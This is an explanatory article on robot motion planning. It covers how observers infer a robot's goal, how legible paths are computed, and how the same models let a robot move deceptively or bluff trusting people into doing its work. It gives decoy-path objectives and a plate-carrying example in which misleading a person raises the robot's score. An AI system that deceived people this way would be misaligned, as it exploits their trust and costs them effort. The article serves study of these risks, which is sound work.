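# Legible and Manipulative Robot Behaviour: When Communicating an Objective Becomes a Way of Influencing People

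## How people work out what a robot is trying to do

Legible motion is robot movement that lets a person watching tell early and confidently what the robot is about to do. Engineers want it wherever a robot and a person share a task, because each has to anticipate the other. The same techniques can also produce movement that misleads a person, so the subject includes deception and manipulation.

Suppose a robot arm and a person are clearing a table, and two cups remain, side by side. The person wants to pick up whichever cup the arm is leaving, and once the arm starts to move, has perhaps a second to decide which one that is. If the person guesses wrong, both reach for the same cup and one of them has to back off. Dragan's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, describes a similar scene with a bottle and a plate. Dragan points out that most robot motion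 is purely functional, meaning that it gets the gripper to the object without hitting anything. That is enough for a robot working alone, but a person at the table is watching the arm and will act on what they see.

### Reasoning backward from movement to aim

People infer one another's goals all the time, and it is harder than it feels. *'Obsessed with goals'* (Csibra and Gergely, 2007) gives the example of someone pouring water from a bottle into a cup. The goal might be to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup down or measure the water, and an observer can't tell which from the pouring alone. This is an inverse problem. Many causes could have produced the same effect, so the observer needs a further assumption to choose among them. People face the same problem when they judge a surface's shape from its shading, and their visual system resolves it by assuming that light comes from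 above, which is usually true but can be wrong under artificial light.

For actions, the corresponding assumption is the *principle of rational action*. Observers expect an agent to take the most efficient means to its goal that the situation allows. If they know that the arm is going for the right-hand cup, they can predict that it will move more or less straight there, which Csibra and Gergely call "goal-to-action" inference. If they see only the movement, they can work out which end state it would bring about efficiently and take that to be the goal, which Csibra and Gergely call "action-to-goal" inference.

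People can also guess a robot's aim by remembering what a similar movement led to last time, or by asking what they would want if they moved like that. Memory is little help with a machine they have never watched, and imagining themselves in the robot's place works badly when the robot is an arm on a fixed base. Efficiency is a standard they can apply to almost anything that moves, but only if they know something about its constraints. If an arm has to take a detour because its elbow bends only so far, a person who does not know this may look for a meaning in the detour.

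### Bayes' rule with two cups

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this reasoning into arithmetic. Planning runs from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. The observer runs the plan in reverse, using Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence comes in:

P(goal | movement, situation) ∝ P(movement | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

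The probability of a goal after seeing the movement is proportional to the probability of that movement if the goal were the true one (the *likelihood*) multiplied by the probability of the goal before anything moved (the *prior*). Dividing each product by the sum of the products for all possible goals gives probabilities that add up to one.

The likelihood encodes the principle of rational action. If the goal is a particular cup, an efficient movement toward it has a high probability and a wasteful one has a low but nonzero probability. Baker and colleagues assume that the mover favours the best action but does not always take it, and a single parameter in their model sets how reliably the mover chooses that action.

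Suppose the person has no idea which cup the arm will take, so that each has a prior of 0.5. The arm sets off straight toward the right cup. Because the cups stand close together, an arm bound for the left cup might well begin in nearly the same way. Say, with figures invented for the purpose, that this opening has a probability of 0.45 if the right cup is the goal and 0.25 if the left cup is. Then

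P(right | opening) = (0.45 × 0.5) / (0.45 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

The person now leans slightly toward the right cup. A further stretch of movement with the same two likelihoods would raise the probability they give it to about 0.76. The result also depends on the prior. If the robot has gone for the left cup four times out of five in the past, the person starts at 0.2 for the right cup, and the same opening movement raises that only to 0.31.

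The possible goals can also be more complex than a choice between two cups. When an arm stops halfway and turns back, an observer might attribute this to sloppy control, a change of goal, or an intermediate goal on the way to the final one. Baker and colleagues wrote a version of their model for each of these innocent explanations, any of which would also fit a deliberate feint.

### Legible, predictable, transparent, deceptive

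Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define *legible* motion as motion that lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. *Predictable* motion is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. They compare the two kinds of motion to handwriting. People take care to write legibly when someone else has to read the result, but in a diary they use their usual scrawl, which is what a friend would expect to find there.

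It is tempting to think that a robot which moves as expected will also make its goal clear. The cups show why this can fail. Give the arm five possible openings, with equal priors and, again, invented likelihoods:

| Opening movement | Probability if bound for the right cup | Probability if bound for the left cup | Resulting belief in the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight toward the right cup | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
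| Wide swing to the right | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Up the middle | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Straight toward the left cup | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Wide swing to the left | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

If the robot's true goal is the right cup, the straight reach is the predictable motion, because an arm reaching for that cup is more likely to start that way than any other. The wide swing to the right is one-fifth as likely and wastes effort, but it leaves the person 90 per cent sure of the goal, since an arm reaching for the left cup would almost never swing that way. Predictability depends on how probable the movement is given the true goal, while legibility also depends on how probable it would be given the rival goal, and on how early the difference shows. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off for two adjacent targets, where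 a straight line is efficient but ambiguous and an early curve is less efficient but makes the target clearer.

Legibility and predictability don't conflict when the cups are at opposite ends of the table. An arm reaching for the left end would not start by moving right, so a straight reach makes the goal as clear as possible. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) makes this point about a robot in a corridor, where the efficient path to one end rules out the other. Legible motion can also be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to exaggeration. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that jitter or abrupt replanning can surprise people even when the robot's goal is obvious.

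Researchers use terms such as "explicable" and "predictable" inconsistently. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) try to standardise them, using "explicable" for behaviour that matches expectations given a known goal and "predictable" for behaviour whose remaining steps an observer can foresee. They also note that behaviour may match expectations even when the observer has the wrong goal in mind, if the robot reaches the expected goal while doing something else. For example, an arm that clears the cups as expected while photographing the room is predictable throughout.

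"Transparent" is a looser word. Some authors use it to mean legible, but *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) applies it to any hidden state of the robot, including what it is able to do. A robot is transparent if people form different beliefs when its hidden state differs, and *opaque* if they form the same belief whatever that state is. If one of the cups is heavy and the person does not know whether the gripper can lift it, a robot that takes the heavy cup when it can, and the light one when it cannot, is transparent about its strength. A robot that takes the light cup in either case is opaque, because the person learns nothing about the gripper. Judging whether a robot is transparent requires comparing what the strong robot would do with what the weak one would do, so observing a single movement is not enough.

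*Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) defines deceptive motion as motion that leads an observer to believe the robot is not heading for its actual goal. At the table, an arm reaching for the cup on the right would swing wide to the left, keep the person's belief in that goal near 0.10, and turn at the last moment. Dragan and colleagues distinguish showing something false, as this swing does, from hiding the truth, as an arm does when it moves up the middle and commits late. They count both as deception. The second is doubtful on a strict reading of their definition, because a person left at even odds does not yet believe anything false, so it falls on the border between deceiving people and merely not telling them.

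A robot can also mislead people by accident, for example when its arm swings left to avoid a vase. Dragan and colleagues remark that a robot able to calculate deceptive motion could detect and avoid such accidents, which is a fair argument for building in that ability even when nobody wants the robot to deceive anyone.

### What a robot gains

Engineers commonly build such robots around an *objective*, or reward function, which is a formula that scores states of the world and the robot's actions. The software then searches for the actions with the highest total score. For the arm, the formula might add points for every cup off the table and subtract points for time and effort. A goal such as "the right cup" is the result of that search on one occasion. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) define one reward function for the robot and another for the person.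 The two may agree or differ, for instance over how much each side's effort should count.

A robot's "own gain" means a higher score. An arm that avoids lifting a heavy cup scores higher because somebody decided that it should lose points for effort, perhaps to reduce motor wear, to save electricity, or to help the user. The score alone therefore doesn't show who benefits. Robots that help too much are a common problem in rehabilitation, so Losey and Sadigh consider robots rewarded for getting people more involved. A robot that scores by leaving the lifting to a patient may be doing exactly what the patient needs, whereas in a warehouse the same behaviour might serve only the firm that owns the robot.

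A robot can have an objective without having a goal of its own. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) deals with robots that help a person steer toward a target the person has chosen. The robot's movements show which target it has inferred the person wants and how confident it is in that inference. Although the person chooses the target, the robot's designers still had to decide what counts as good help.

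The objective is also harder to infer than the goal. One reach toward the right cup is decent evidence about which cup the arm will take, but very weak evidence about the objective, because many objectives would have sent the arm to the same place.

### Choosing which inference to cause

So far, the person has inferred the robot's goal from movements that the robot made without considering the observer. But designers can give the robot an *observer model*, a calculation like the table above that predicts what a person will believe after each possible movement. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa imagine the robot going from being able to tell what the observer believes to saying, "I know how to make you believe I am grasping this".

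The software can now choose a row of the table by its last column. The motion is legible if the software picks the opening that raises belief in the true goal the most, and deceptive if it picks the one that lowers that belief the most. The trajectory formulas for the two are closely related. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) classes legible motion as a form of implicit communication, in which people infer meaning from an action and its context, and also considers illegible planning.

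A person who uses the likelihoods in the table assumes that the arm is moving to get a cup, and doesn't allow for the possibility that it is moving in order to be seen. Losey and Sadigh regard this as a kind of trust, in which people who believe a robot is purely pursuing its objective also believe that its actions are not meant to influence them. In their example of a robot that does try to influence someone, it fetches one plate when it could carry two, so that the person will fetch the other.

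Suppose a warier person thinks that an arm bound for the left cup is as likely to feint right as an arm bound for the right cup is to swing that way honestly. The 0.01 in the table becomes 0.09. After a wide swing to the right, the person's belief that the arm is bound for the right cup falls from 0.90 to 0.50, so the swing carries no information. Making people suspicious would therefore protect them from feints, but it would also stop them from learning anything from honest swings. Legible motion, at least when it is exaggerated, and deceptive motion both work because people do not expect to be deceived.

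A movement can also be truthful and still leave open whether the robot is being manipulative. Suppose the left cup is heavier and the arm's objective subtracts points for effort. The arm swings wide to the right early on, making its target obvious, and takes the lighter cup, as it was always going to. The person correctly infers where the arm is going and picks up the heavy cup, so the table is cleared sooner than it would have been. But the robot's software chose that swing because it predicted what the person would do next, and the prediction raised the swing's score. An onlooker could describe the same movement as considerate signalling or as a way to avoid lifting the heavy cup.

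## Motion planning models that show a goal or hide it

The likelihoods in the cup example were made up. A robot that picks its movements for their effect on an observer has to calculate them for any path it might take. Dragan and Srinivasa base the calculation on how much effort a movement would waste on the way to each cup.

### From wasted effort to belief

Call the starting point S, the arm's present position Q and a candidate goal G. The calculation needs three costs. C(S→Q) is the cost of the path the arm has taken so far, V(Q→G) is the cost of the cheapest way on from there to the goal, and V(S→G) is the cost of the cheapest path from the start. The observer's belief in G is then

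P(G | path so far) = exp(−[C(S→Q) + V(Q→G) − V(S→G)]) × P(G) / Z

The term in square brackets is the size of the detour, which is the cost of the whole trip to G if the arm continues from here as efficiently as possible, minus the cost of going there directly. The exponential turns a detour of zero into 1 and a long detour into a number close to 0. As before, P(G) is the prior, and dividing by Z makes the beliefs sum to 1.

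On a grid laid over the table, the arm starts at (0, 0), the right cup, which is the true goal, is at (1, 2), and the left cup is at (−1, 2). Cost is path length, and both cups have equal prior probability. Each cup is about 2.24 units from the start.

| Arm's position | Detour if bound for the right cup | Detour if bound for the left cup | Belief in the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1), halfway along the direct path | 0 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
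| (1, 1), exaggerated to the right | 0.18 | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| (0, 1), up the middle | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| (−1, 1), swinging to the left | 1.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

At (1, 1), for instance, the arm has travelled 1.41 units and is 1 unit from the right cup, so the whole trip would be 2.41 units, 0.18 longer than the direct route. The left cup is 2.24 units away, so a trip there would be 1.41 units longer than its direct route. The exponentials of these two detours, each negated, are 0.837 and 0.243, and the first is 77 per cent of their sum.

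The cost of the path so far adds the same amount to both detours, so it cancels out. If the arm had moved left before reaching (1, 1), the belief would still be 0.77. The model assumes that observers judge by the arm's current position and ignore its earlier movements, which is a strong assumption about someone who has just watched it change direction.

The formula's result also depends on the unit of length. Halving the unit doubles every cost and raises the belief halfway along the direct path from 0.66 to 0.80, although nothing on the table has moved. Anyone using the formula therefore has to choose a scale that matches how strictly real observers judge wasted effort. The model of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum has a separate parameter for this.

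### The legibility score and the trust region

To score a whole path, Dragan and Srinivasa average the belief in the true goal over the course of the movement and give early moments more weight:

Legibility(path) = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

T is the total duration, so the weight falls steadily to zero as the arm arrives. By the time the gripper closes on a cup, anyone can see which cup it is, so the information is no longer much use.

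A rough check uses the beliefs a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the movement, weighted 3, 2 and 1. On the straight path they are 0.57, 0.66 and 0.78, and the score is about 0.64. If the arm goes through (1, 1) at a steady speed, they are 0.61, 0.74 and 0.82, and the score rises to 0.69, with a path 8 per cent longer than the straight one. Going through (−1, 1) instead makes the path 63 per cent longer than the straight one and lowers the score to 0.35.

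The software finds a legible path by starting with the one an observer would most expect and gradually bending it to raise the score. It may stop at a path that scores better than similar paths but isn't the best overall. The path bends more when the goals are close together. It also bends more when they are close to the robot, because an arm could still easily switch from one to the other. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, since bending either way would suggest one of the other goals. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the legible path has the drawback of passing closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because the two goals are easiest to tell apart there.

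Without a limit, the path may keep bending further. With path length as the cost, belief in the right cup cannot exceed 0.88, because the left cup is never more than 2 units further from the arm than the right one. But Dragan and Srinivasa use the squared speed of the arm, added up over the movement. With that cost, every further step to the right widens the gap between the costs of reaching the two cups, so the score keeps rising even as the arm swings out past the edge of the table. A person would have concluded long before then that the robot was broken or had a different goal. The model cannot reach that conclusion because it divides all its belief among the listed goals, which do not include "neither".

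Dragan and Srinivasa deal with this by adding a constraint, C(whole path) ≤ β, and call the set of paths that satisfy it a *trust region*. The robot may be as legible as it can within this region, but they don't trust their formula to predict what people will think outside it. The value of β has to come from tests on people, which showed that exaggeration helps only up to a point. The constraint keeps the robot away from the paths for which the observer model is wrong, though they acknowledge that it doesn't repair the model.

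A more basic difficulty is knowing what people count as efficient. A straight line is a safe guess for a dot on a screen, but the answer is much less clear for an arm with seven joints, and observers may disagree. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest either learning the cost function from movements that people demonstrate or getting people used to the robot's way of moving until they expect it.

### The same observer, with the aim reversed

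For deceptive motion, Dragan and colleagues keep the formula for belief exactly as it is and look for the path that minimises

∫ P(true goal | path up to t) dt

This time every moment counts equally, so the robot has as much reason to deceive late in the movement as early on.

Dragan and colleagues also asked six members of the public and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a simple robot character with no face or eyes. In about two-thirds of cases, people had it make an exaggerated move toward the wrong goal. Others had it waver between the goals or hide its choice for as long as possible. Each of these strategies corresponds to a different objective:

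| Strategy | What the software looks for |
|---|---|
| Decoy | The largest ∫ P(decoy goal \| path up to t) dt |
| Switching | The largest ∫ P(σ(t) \| path up to t) dt, where σ(t) is the goal to suggest at time t |
| Ambiguous | The smallest ∫ \|P(true goal \| path up to t) − P(other goal \| path up to t)\| dt |

For switching, Dragan and colleagues had σ alternate by quarters between the wrong goal and the true one, starting with the wrong goal and ending with the true one. When there are only two goals, the decoy objective is the same as the general one, because whatever the true goal loses, the other gains.

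The decoy is the most deceptive of these by the model's own measure. When the arm moves up the middle, the observer's belief in the right cup stays at 0.50, so they know they are unsure and can wait until the arm commits to a cup. With the decoy, that belief is 0.23 at (−1, 1) on the grid, so the observer is 77 per cent sure of the left cup and has good reason to act on it. Switching reveals the true goal for part of the time. Only the decoy makes people confident of something false, and it does so for most of the movement.

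In the animator's favourite path, the robot slid sideways until it was lined up with the wrong goal, moved towards it, and turned away at the last moment. The software could not produce this path because its optimisation method favours smooth curves and is largely unable to generate such abrupt turns.

Planners that choose a sequence of steps, rather than the shape of a curve, allow the same reversal. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) treats legibility and concealment as two variants of one problem. A legible plan leaves the observer with at most j goals that fit what they have seen. A concealing plan leaves at least k, one real and the rest decoys. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, a path's legibility and illegibility add up to one, so the path through (−1, 1), with a legibility of 0.35, has an illegibility of 0.65.

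### Legible to whom?

All this assumes that the observer sees the whole scene. Someone sitting beside the robot may hardly notice a swing to the right that is obvious from across the table. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, therefore project the path onto the flat image that the observer sees and calculate the costs in that image. Seen from the side, the more distant of two bottles appears higher in the image, so a robot reaching for it should exaggerate its motion upward. To an observer with a complete view, this upward motion is less legible than a swing to the right would have been.

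They tested this with videos of a simulated robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. People who watched the motion planned for their viewpoint named the right bottle 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the motion planned for an all-seeing observer. Both figures are below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The second is so low that the motion seems to have pointed many people to the wrong bottle, even though it was planned to make the goal clear.

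In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022) planned paths for a robot waiter heading for one of two tables in a restaurant, where it has many observers at once. Their score gives a point on the path more weight the closer it is to the centre of a diner's view, and none if it is out of sight. This replaces the extra weight on early moments, which is useless when the diner can't see the start of the path. In an online study, 300 people watched videos showing the view from five seats at one table and moved a slider to show where they thought the robot was going.

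Tailored paths helped diners with restricted views. From the worst-placed seat, the visible share of the path rose from 25 per cent to about 44 per cent, and people there were correctly sure which table the robot was heading for during a longer final part of its path. Diners who could already see most of the room gained little or nothing. A path tailored to one seat was often less clear from the other seats when the robot was going to the other table, but such differences were not statistically significant when it was coming to the diners' own table.

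Some tailored paths also caused more moments of confusion, apparently because a sharp turn made the robot look as if it would pass the table. When Taylor and colleagues asked people how they had judged the destination, 158 mentioned the direction of movement, 92 mentioned the robot's eyes or where it seemed to be looking, and 63 mentioned its distance from the tables. These answers fit poorly with the observer model, in which direction and gaze matter only through their effect on the remaining distance.

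The same path can reveal more to one observer than to another, and a planner can exploit the difference. The planner in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* gives every observer a "motive" between −1 and +1. It adds up the legibility of the part of the path that friendly observers, those with positive motives, can see, and the illegibility of the part that unfriendly observers, those with negative motives, can see. Each observer's contribution is multiplied by the size of their motive. The robot can often achieve both aims by staying out of unfriendly observers' sight. In some layouts, though, it does better by staying in an unfriendly observer's view and heading for a decoy, because an observer who sees nothing is harder to mislead.

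### Showing an objective through a choice of situations

One reach is weak evidence of a robot's objective, so people need to see more of its behaviour before they can predict what it will do in a new situation. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) studied this with a simulated self-driving car. The car's reward is a weighted sum of features such as closeness to another car, acceleration, turning and progress toward its goal. A car that puts a high weight on keeping its distance will brake and merge behind the other car, while one that puts more weight on progress will speed up and cut in front.

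Huang and colleagues use software to choose the situations in which people see the car, leaving its driving unchanged. The car always does what is best by its true weights. A cautious car and an aggressive one behave alike on an empty road, so observers learn nothing from seeing them there, but the two differ when another car is in the next lane. The software picks from 21,216 highway situations one at a time, always choosing the one that would most raise an observer's belief in the true weights. It stops after ten or when no further example would help.

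To do this, the robot needs a model of how people learn from examples. A perfect reasoner would rule out every set of weights for which the observed driving was not exactly optimal, and one example was enough for it. People cannot make such fine distinctions, so Huang and colleagues tried models in which a person keeps a set of weights in mind if it would have led to roughly similar driving. "Similar" could mean a similar reward, a similar path, or the same broad strategy, such as merging in front. A set of weights that did not fit could either be ruled out or become less likely.

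Of 191 people recruited online, the 161 who passed an attention check were included. After watching the examples, participants saw six new situations and chose which of four possible paths in each best matched the car's style. The best results came from examples chosen using the model in which people discard any weights that would have produced a visibly different path. These examples did significantly better than those chosen using the model of a perfect reasoner. But they did not significantly outperform eight examples from randomly chosen situations, so at that point there was little evidence that careful selection helped.

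The reason was that people generalised too far. Those who had seen the car merge only in front assumed that it always did. When the right answer was to merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues then required the software to cover each kind of strategy, and the examples it chose did beat random ones, though narrowly (p = 0.049, not corrected for multiple comparisons). The number of examples made almost no difference.

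Each example was honest, in that the car really would drive like that in that situation, but an incomplete set left people with a false idea of how it would drive elsewhere. A company could easily use the method to deceive customers on purpose. It could choose examples that maximise belief in more attractive weights rather than the true ones, showing only the occasions when an aggressive car happens to give way. Checking the clips one at a time would not reveal the deception. Huang and colleagues did not try using the method this way.

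### Learning legible motion from data

The planners described so far compute each path from a formula. More recent systems learn from examples of whole paths, often with a *diffusion model*, a program that starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a usable path remains. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* describes one with an adjustable legibility setting from −1 to +1. Its developers generated a large, varied set of curves, ranked them by a legibility score and trained the model to produce a path for any setting in that range. In simulated reaching tasks with two blocks, the paths changed smoothly as the setting changed.

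They call the bottom of the dial "most ambiguous", but their score is based on the probability of the true goal, with extra weight on the early part of the path. With only two blocks, the lowest-scoring path makes the wrong block look likely, as the decoy objective does. A path that kept an observer at even odds would score higher. A user who turned the dial all the way down to make the robot discreet might therefore get a misleading one. Nobody has yet asked people who watched these paths what they thought the robot was doing, so whether the paths would mislead people is an open question.

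*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to steer an existing diffusion model by attaching small modules, without changing the model itself. One module learns from the most legible fifth of 200 demonstrations and another from the most efficient fifth. The legible module takes over when a simple geometric test finds another object in a zone where it could be confused with the target. Otherwise, the efficient module is used. In ambiguous scenes with a simulated arm, the measure of separation from the wrong object rose from 0.52 to 0.70, while efficiency fell from 0.67 to 0.43. In clear scenes, efficiency rose from 0.65 to 0.80. These are geometric measures, and the researchers have not yet tested how people read the paths.

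Jacquet Crétides and colleagues suggest that the same procedure could teach other qualities of movement, such as safety. By the same reasoning, it could teach deception. A developer would have to train a module on the *least* legible fifth of the demonstrations, provided that these include curves leaning toward the wrong object, but would not have to change the large model or the training method. The modules are unlikely to go beyond what the demonstrations contain, so the main safeguard is the choice of demonstrations, which anyone with access to the data can change.

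### What the formulas leave out

None of these formulas has a term for what the person wants. C and V stand for the effort that an observer expects the robot to save, and β limits how strange the robot may look. Even an observer's "motive" is a number that somebody sets in advance to determine whether the robot informs or misleads that observer. Dragan and colleagues mention uses for deceptive motion in sport and in physical therapy, where a machine might trick patients into pushing harder. The formulas give a decoy path the same score whether it helps or harms the person it fools.

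A highly legible robot can also serve its user badly. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the robot picks movements that would be much more probable if the user wanted the object it has predicted than if they wanted any other. If it is confident in a wrong prediction, its movements will very clearly signal the wrong object. The study did not test such cases, but its discussion warns that clear and forceful assistance could make the error harder for the user to ignore.

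The observer in these models also never acts. When the arm is at (−1, 1), the observer's belief in the right cup is 0.23 whether the person then grabs a cup, waits, or leaves the room. The robot's score for the path is also the same in each case, even if the person lifts the heavy cup. A model of a robot that benefits from a person's false belief has to include what the person does because of that belief and how much the robot and the person each gain or lose as a result. Game-theoretic models include both.

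## Game theory models in which misleading a person pays the robot

Losey and Sadigh treat a robot and a person as two players in a game. At each time step both act at once, and each player's reward depends on both actions. The robot knows both reward functions, but the person knows only their own and has to infer the robot's from what it does.

In their examples, the person is unsure of one number, the robot's *effort weight* θ, which sets how many points the robot loses for working. A robot with a high effort weight scores best by leaving work to someone else.

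### Four models of the person

The robot's best action depends on how the person will respond, so its designers have to assume something about the person. Losey and Sadigh compare four assumptions.

If the person already knows the robot's effort weight, both sides follow a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither can do better by changing only its own plan. Losey and Sadigh call a robot that plans this way *conservative*, because it never tries to exploit the person's uncertainty. An *optimistic* robot assumes it can make the person believe in any effort weight. It picks the one that would make the person most useful to it, without working out how they would come to believe it.

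A *rational* person does not know the effort weight, but does know that the robot may be acting to shape their belief. A *trusting* person never considers this. They learn from the robot's actions while reading each one as the action of a conservative robot. In symbols, the two differ by one term:

Trusting: choose u to maximise E[R(conservative plan for θ, u)]

Rational: choose u to maximise E[R(strategic plan for θ, u)]

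Here u is the person's own plan, R is their total reward, and E is the average over the effort weights they think possible, weighted by their belief. The strategic plan is what a robot with effort weight θ would do if it took the person's belief into account.

That one term makes a trusting person much easier to plan for. To predict what a rational person will do, the software has to work out how they would interpret the robot's plan. But the best plan depends on that interpretation, so the software must solve for both together. A trusting person's interpretation depends only on conservative plans, which the software can calculate beforehand for every possible weight. It can then predict what the person will do given their current belief, and how each of the robot's possible actions would change that belief.

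The game thus becomes a Markov decision process, a standard planning problem with only one decision maker. The state includes the person's belief as well as physical facts such as the number of plates on a table, and the robot can change either by acting. Losey and Sadigh call this system *underactuated*, an engineering term for a system with fewer controls than moving parts. For example, a driver reversing with a trailer can steer the trailer only by moving the car.

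### Carrying plates

In the main example, a robot and a person are setting a table. They have time for two trips to the kitchen, and on each trip either the robot or the person, but not both, can fetch up to two plates. Each plate on the table at the end earns both of them a point. Whoever fetches n plates in one trip loses θn² points, so fetching two plates loses four times as many points as fetching one. The effort weight θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person.

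Whoever carries on a trip gains 1 − θ points from one plate and 2 − 4θ from two, where θ is the carrier's effort weight. Two plates are better than one if 2 − 4θ > 1 − θ, which means θ < 1/3. One plate is better than none if θ < 1. When a conservative robot carries, it therefore brings two plates if its θ is below 1/3, one if it is between 1/3 and 1, and none if it is higher.

If the person knows that the robot's weight is 0.2, the robot carries two plates on both trips. It earns 4 points for the plates and loses 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 1.6 for effort, which leaves 2.4. The person does nothing and gets 4 points.

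Now suppose the person is trusting and initially thinks every weight between 0 and 1.5 is equally likely. The robot brings one plate on the first trip. The person reasons that a robot with a weight below 1/3 would have brought two plates and a robot with a weight above 1 would have brought none. That leaves weights from 1/3 to 1, which average 2/3, more than three times the true weight. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and fetches two plates on the second trip. The robot's reward is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the person's is 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2.

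| Robot's model of the person | Plates carried by the robot | Plates carried by the person | Robot's reward | Person's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Optimistic | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 4.8 |

By misleading the person, the robot gains 0.4 points while the person loses 2, so their joint total falls from 6.4 to 4.8. The table ends up a plate short, and each side loses a point for that. The robot still gains overall because it saves 1.4 points of effort, whereas the person also spends an extra point of effort.

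The robot would do even better with the optimistic outcome, but a trusting person needs evidence. If the robot brought nothing on the first trip, it would look even less willing, and the person would again fetch two plates on the second. The table would have only two plates, and the robot would score 2. Bringing one plate is the best compromise between getting the job done and looking unable to do more.

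A bluff must also earn the robot more than honestly carrying everything itself. The robot earns 3 − θ if it brings one plate and lets the person fetch two, and 4 − 8θ if it carries everything. The bluff earns more only if θ > 1/7, or about 0.14, so a robot that finds carrying easier than that has no reason to mislead the person.

### When suspicion protects a person

A rational person can do the same calculation. They know that a single plate may come from any robot with a weight between 1/7 and 1, including those that could easily have brought two. Under the same assumption that all weights are equally likely, they get an average of 4/7, which is still well above 1/3, so they fetch the plates anyway.

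Suspicion matters when the person already has good reason to think that the robot finds carrying easy. Losey and Sadigh also try a prior in which the probability of a weight falls exponentially as the weight increases, so that about 96 per cent of the probability lies below 1/3.

| Person | Prior | Estimate after seeing one plate | What the person does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Even, from 0 to 1.5 | 0.67 | Fetches two plates |
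| Rational | Even, from 0 to 1.5 | 0.57 | Fetches two plates |
| Trusting | Mostly low weights | 0.43 | Fetches two plates |
| Rational | Mostly low weights | About 0.24 | Leaves the plates to the robot |

(Losey and Sadigh give 0.22 for the last estimate, but the prior they describe yields about 0.24. Either is below 1/3.)

The trusting person abandons a well-founded opinion after seeing one plate, because no conservative robot with a low weight would have brought just one. The rational person can keep that opinion. With this prior, about 85 per cent of the robots that would gain by bringing one plate are bluffing, so a single plate is weak evidence that the robot can't manage two. If the robot brought one anyway, the person would stay put and the robot would have to fetch two plates itself on the second trip. It would then score 3 − 0.2 × (1 + 4) = 2, less than the 2.4 it gets for honest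 work. So it carries two plates on both trips, and the person gets 4 points.

This comparison formally defines taking advantage of someone's trust as leaving a trusting person with less than a rational person would have had in the same position. With the low-weight prior, the trusting person gets 2 and the rational person gets 4. With the even prior, both get 2, so by this standard the robot is not exploiting trust, even though it makes exactly the same movements and the person is just as much worse off than someone who knew its weight. In that case the robot profits from the person's ignorance of its weight, and being more suspicious would not help them.

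The rational person's defence would undermine itself if it stopped every robot from bluffing, because a single plate would again be reliable evidence of a high effort weight, and a bluff would succeed. A complete solution might need a person who gives in only some of the time. Losey and Sadigh exclude this possibility by assuming an equilibrium in which neither side chooses at random.

### Pulling a table away from its goal

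Losey and Sadigh then simulated a robot and a person pushing a table one metre to a goal within ten seconds. Both lose points if the table is off target at the end, and each also loses points for the force they apply. The weight on this force penalty averages 5 for the robot and 1 for the person, but the person starts out believing that the robot's is only about 0.1. The person therefore expects the robot to do nearly all the work, although the robot's actual weight gives it an incentive to do less.

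Every half second, the simulated person compares the robot's push with the one they expected and adjusts their estimate of the robot's effort weight to narrow the gap. Conservative and optimistic robots push gently toward the goal from the start. A robot that plans for a trusting person first pulls the table away from the goal. The person then raises their estimate and takes over, and the table finishes closer to the goal than with either of the other robots. The person's cost falls, and the pulling robot's overall cost is lower at every learning rate tested, even though it uses more force in total.

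In the plate example, the same kind of behaviour halved the person's reward. The two cases differ in the person's initial belief. A robot with a weight of 0.2 was fit to do the carrying, and the bluff hid this. The table-pushing robot's objective really does penalise the work heavily, so the person's initial belief was far too optimistic, and they were holding back because they expected help that wasn't coming. Making the robot look less willing brought their belief closer to the truth, at least at first.

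It is harder to say whether the person's estimate stopped at the robot's true effort weight. Under the learning rule, gentle pushes toward the goal raise the estimate only until it reaches the true weight, because the robot then pushes exactly as hard as the person expects. Pulling can keep raising the estimate past that point, because a conservative robot would never drag a stationary table backward, however high its effort weight, and so the robot's action never matches what the person expects. Pulling also leaves the table farther from the goal, where the learning rule produces larger adjustments.

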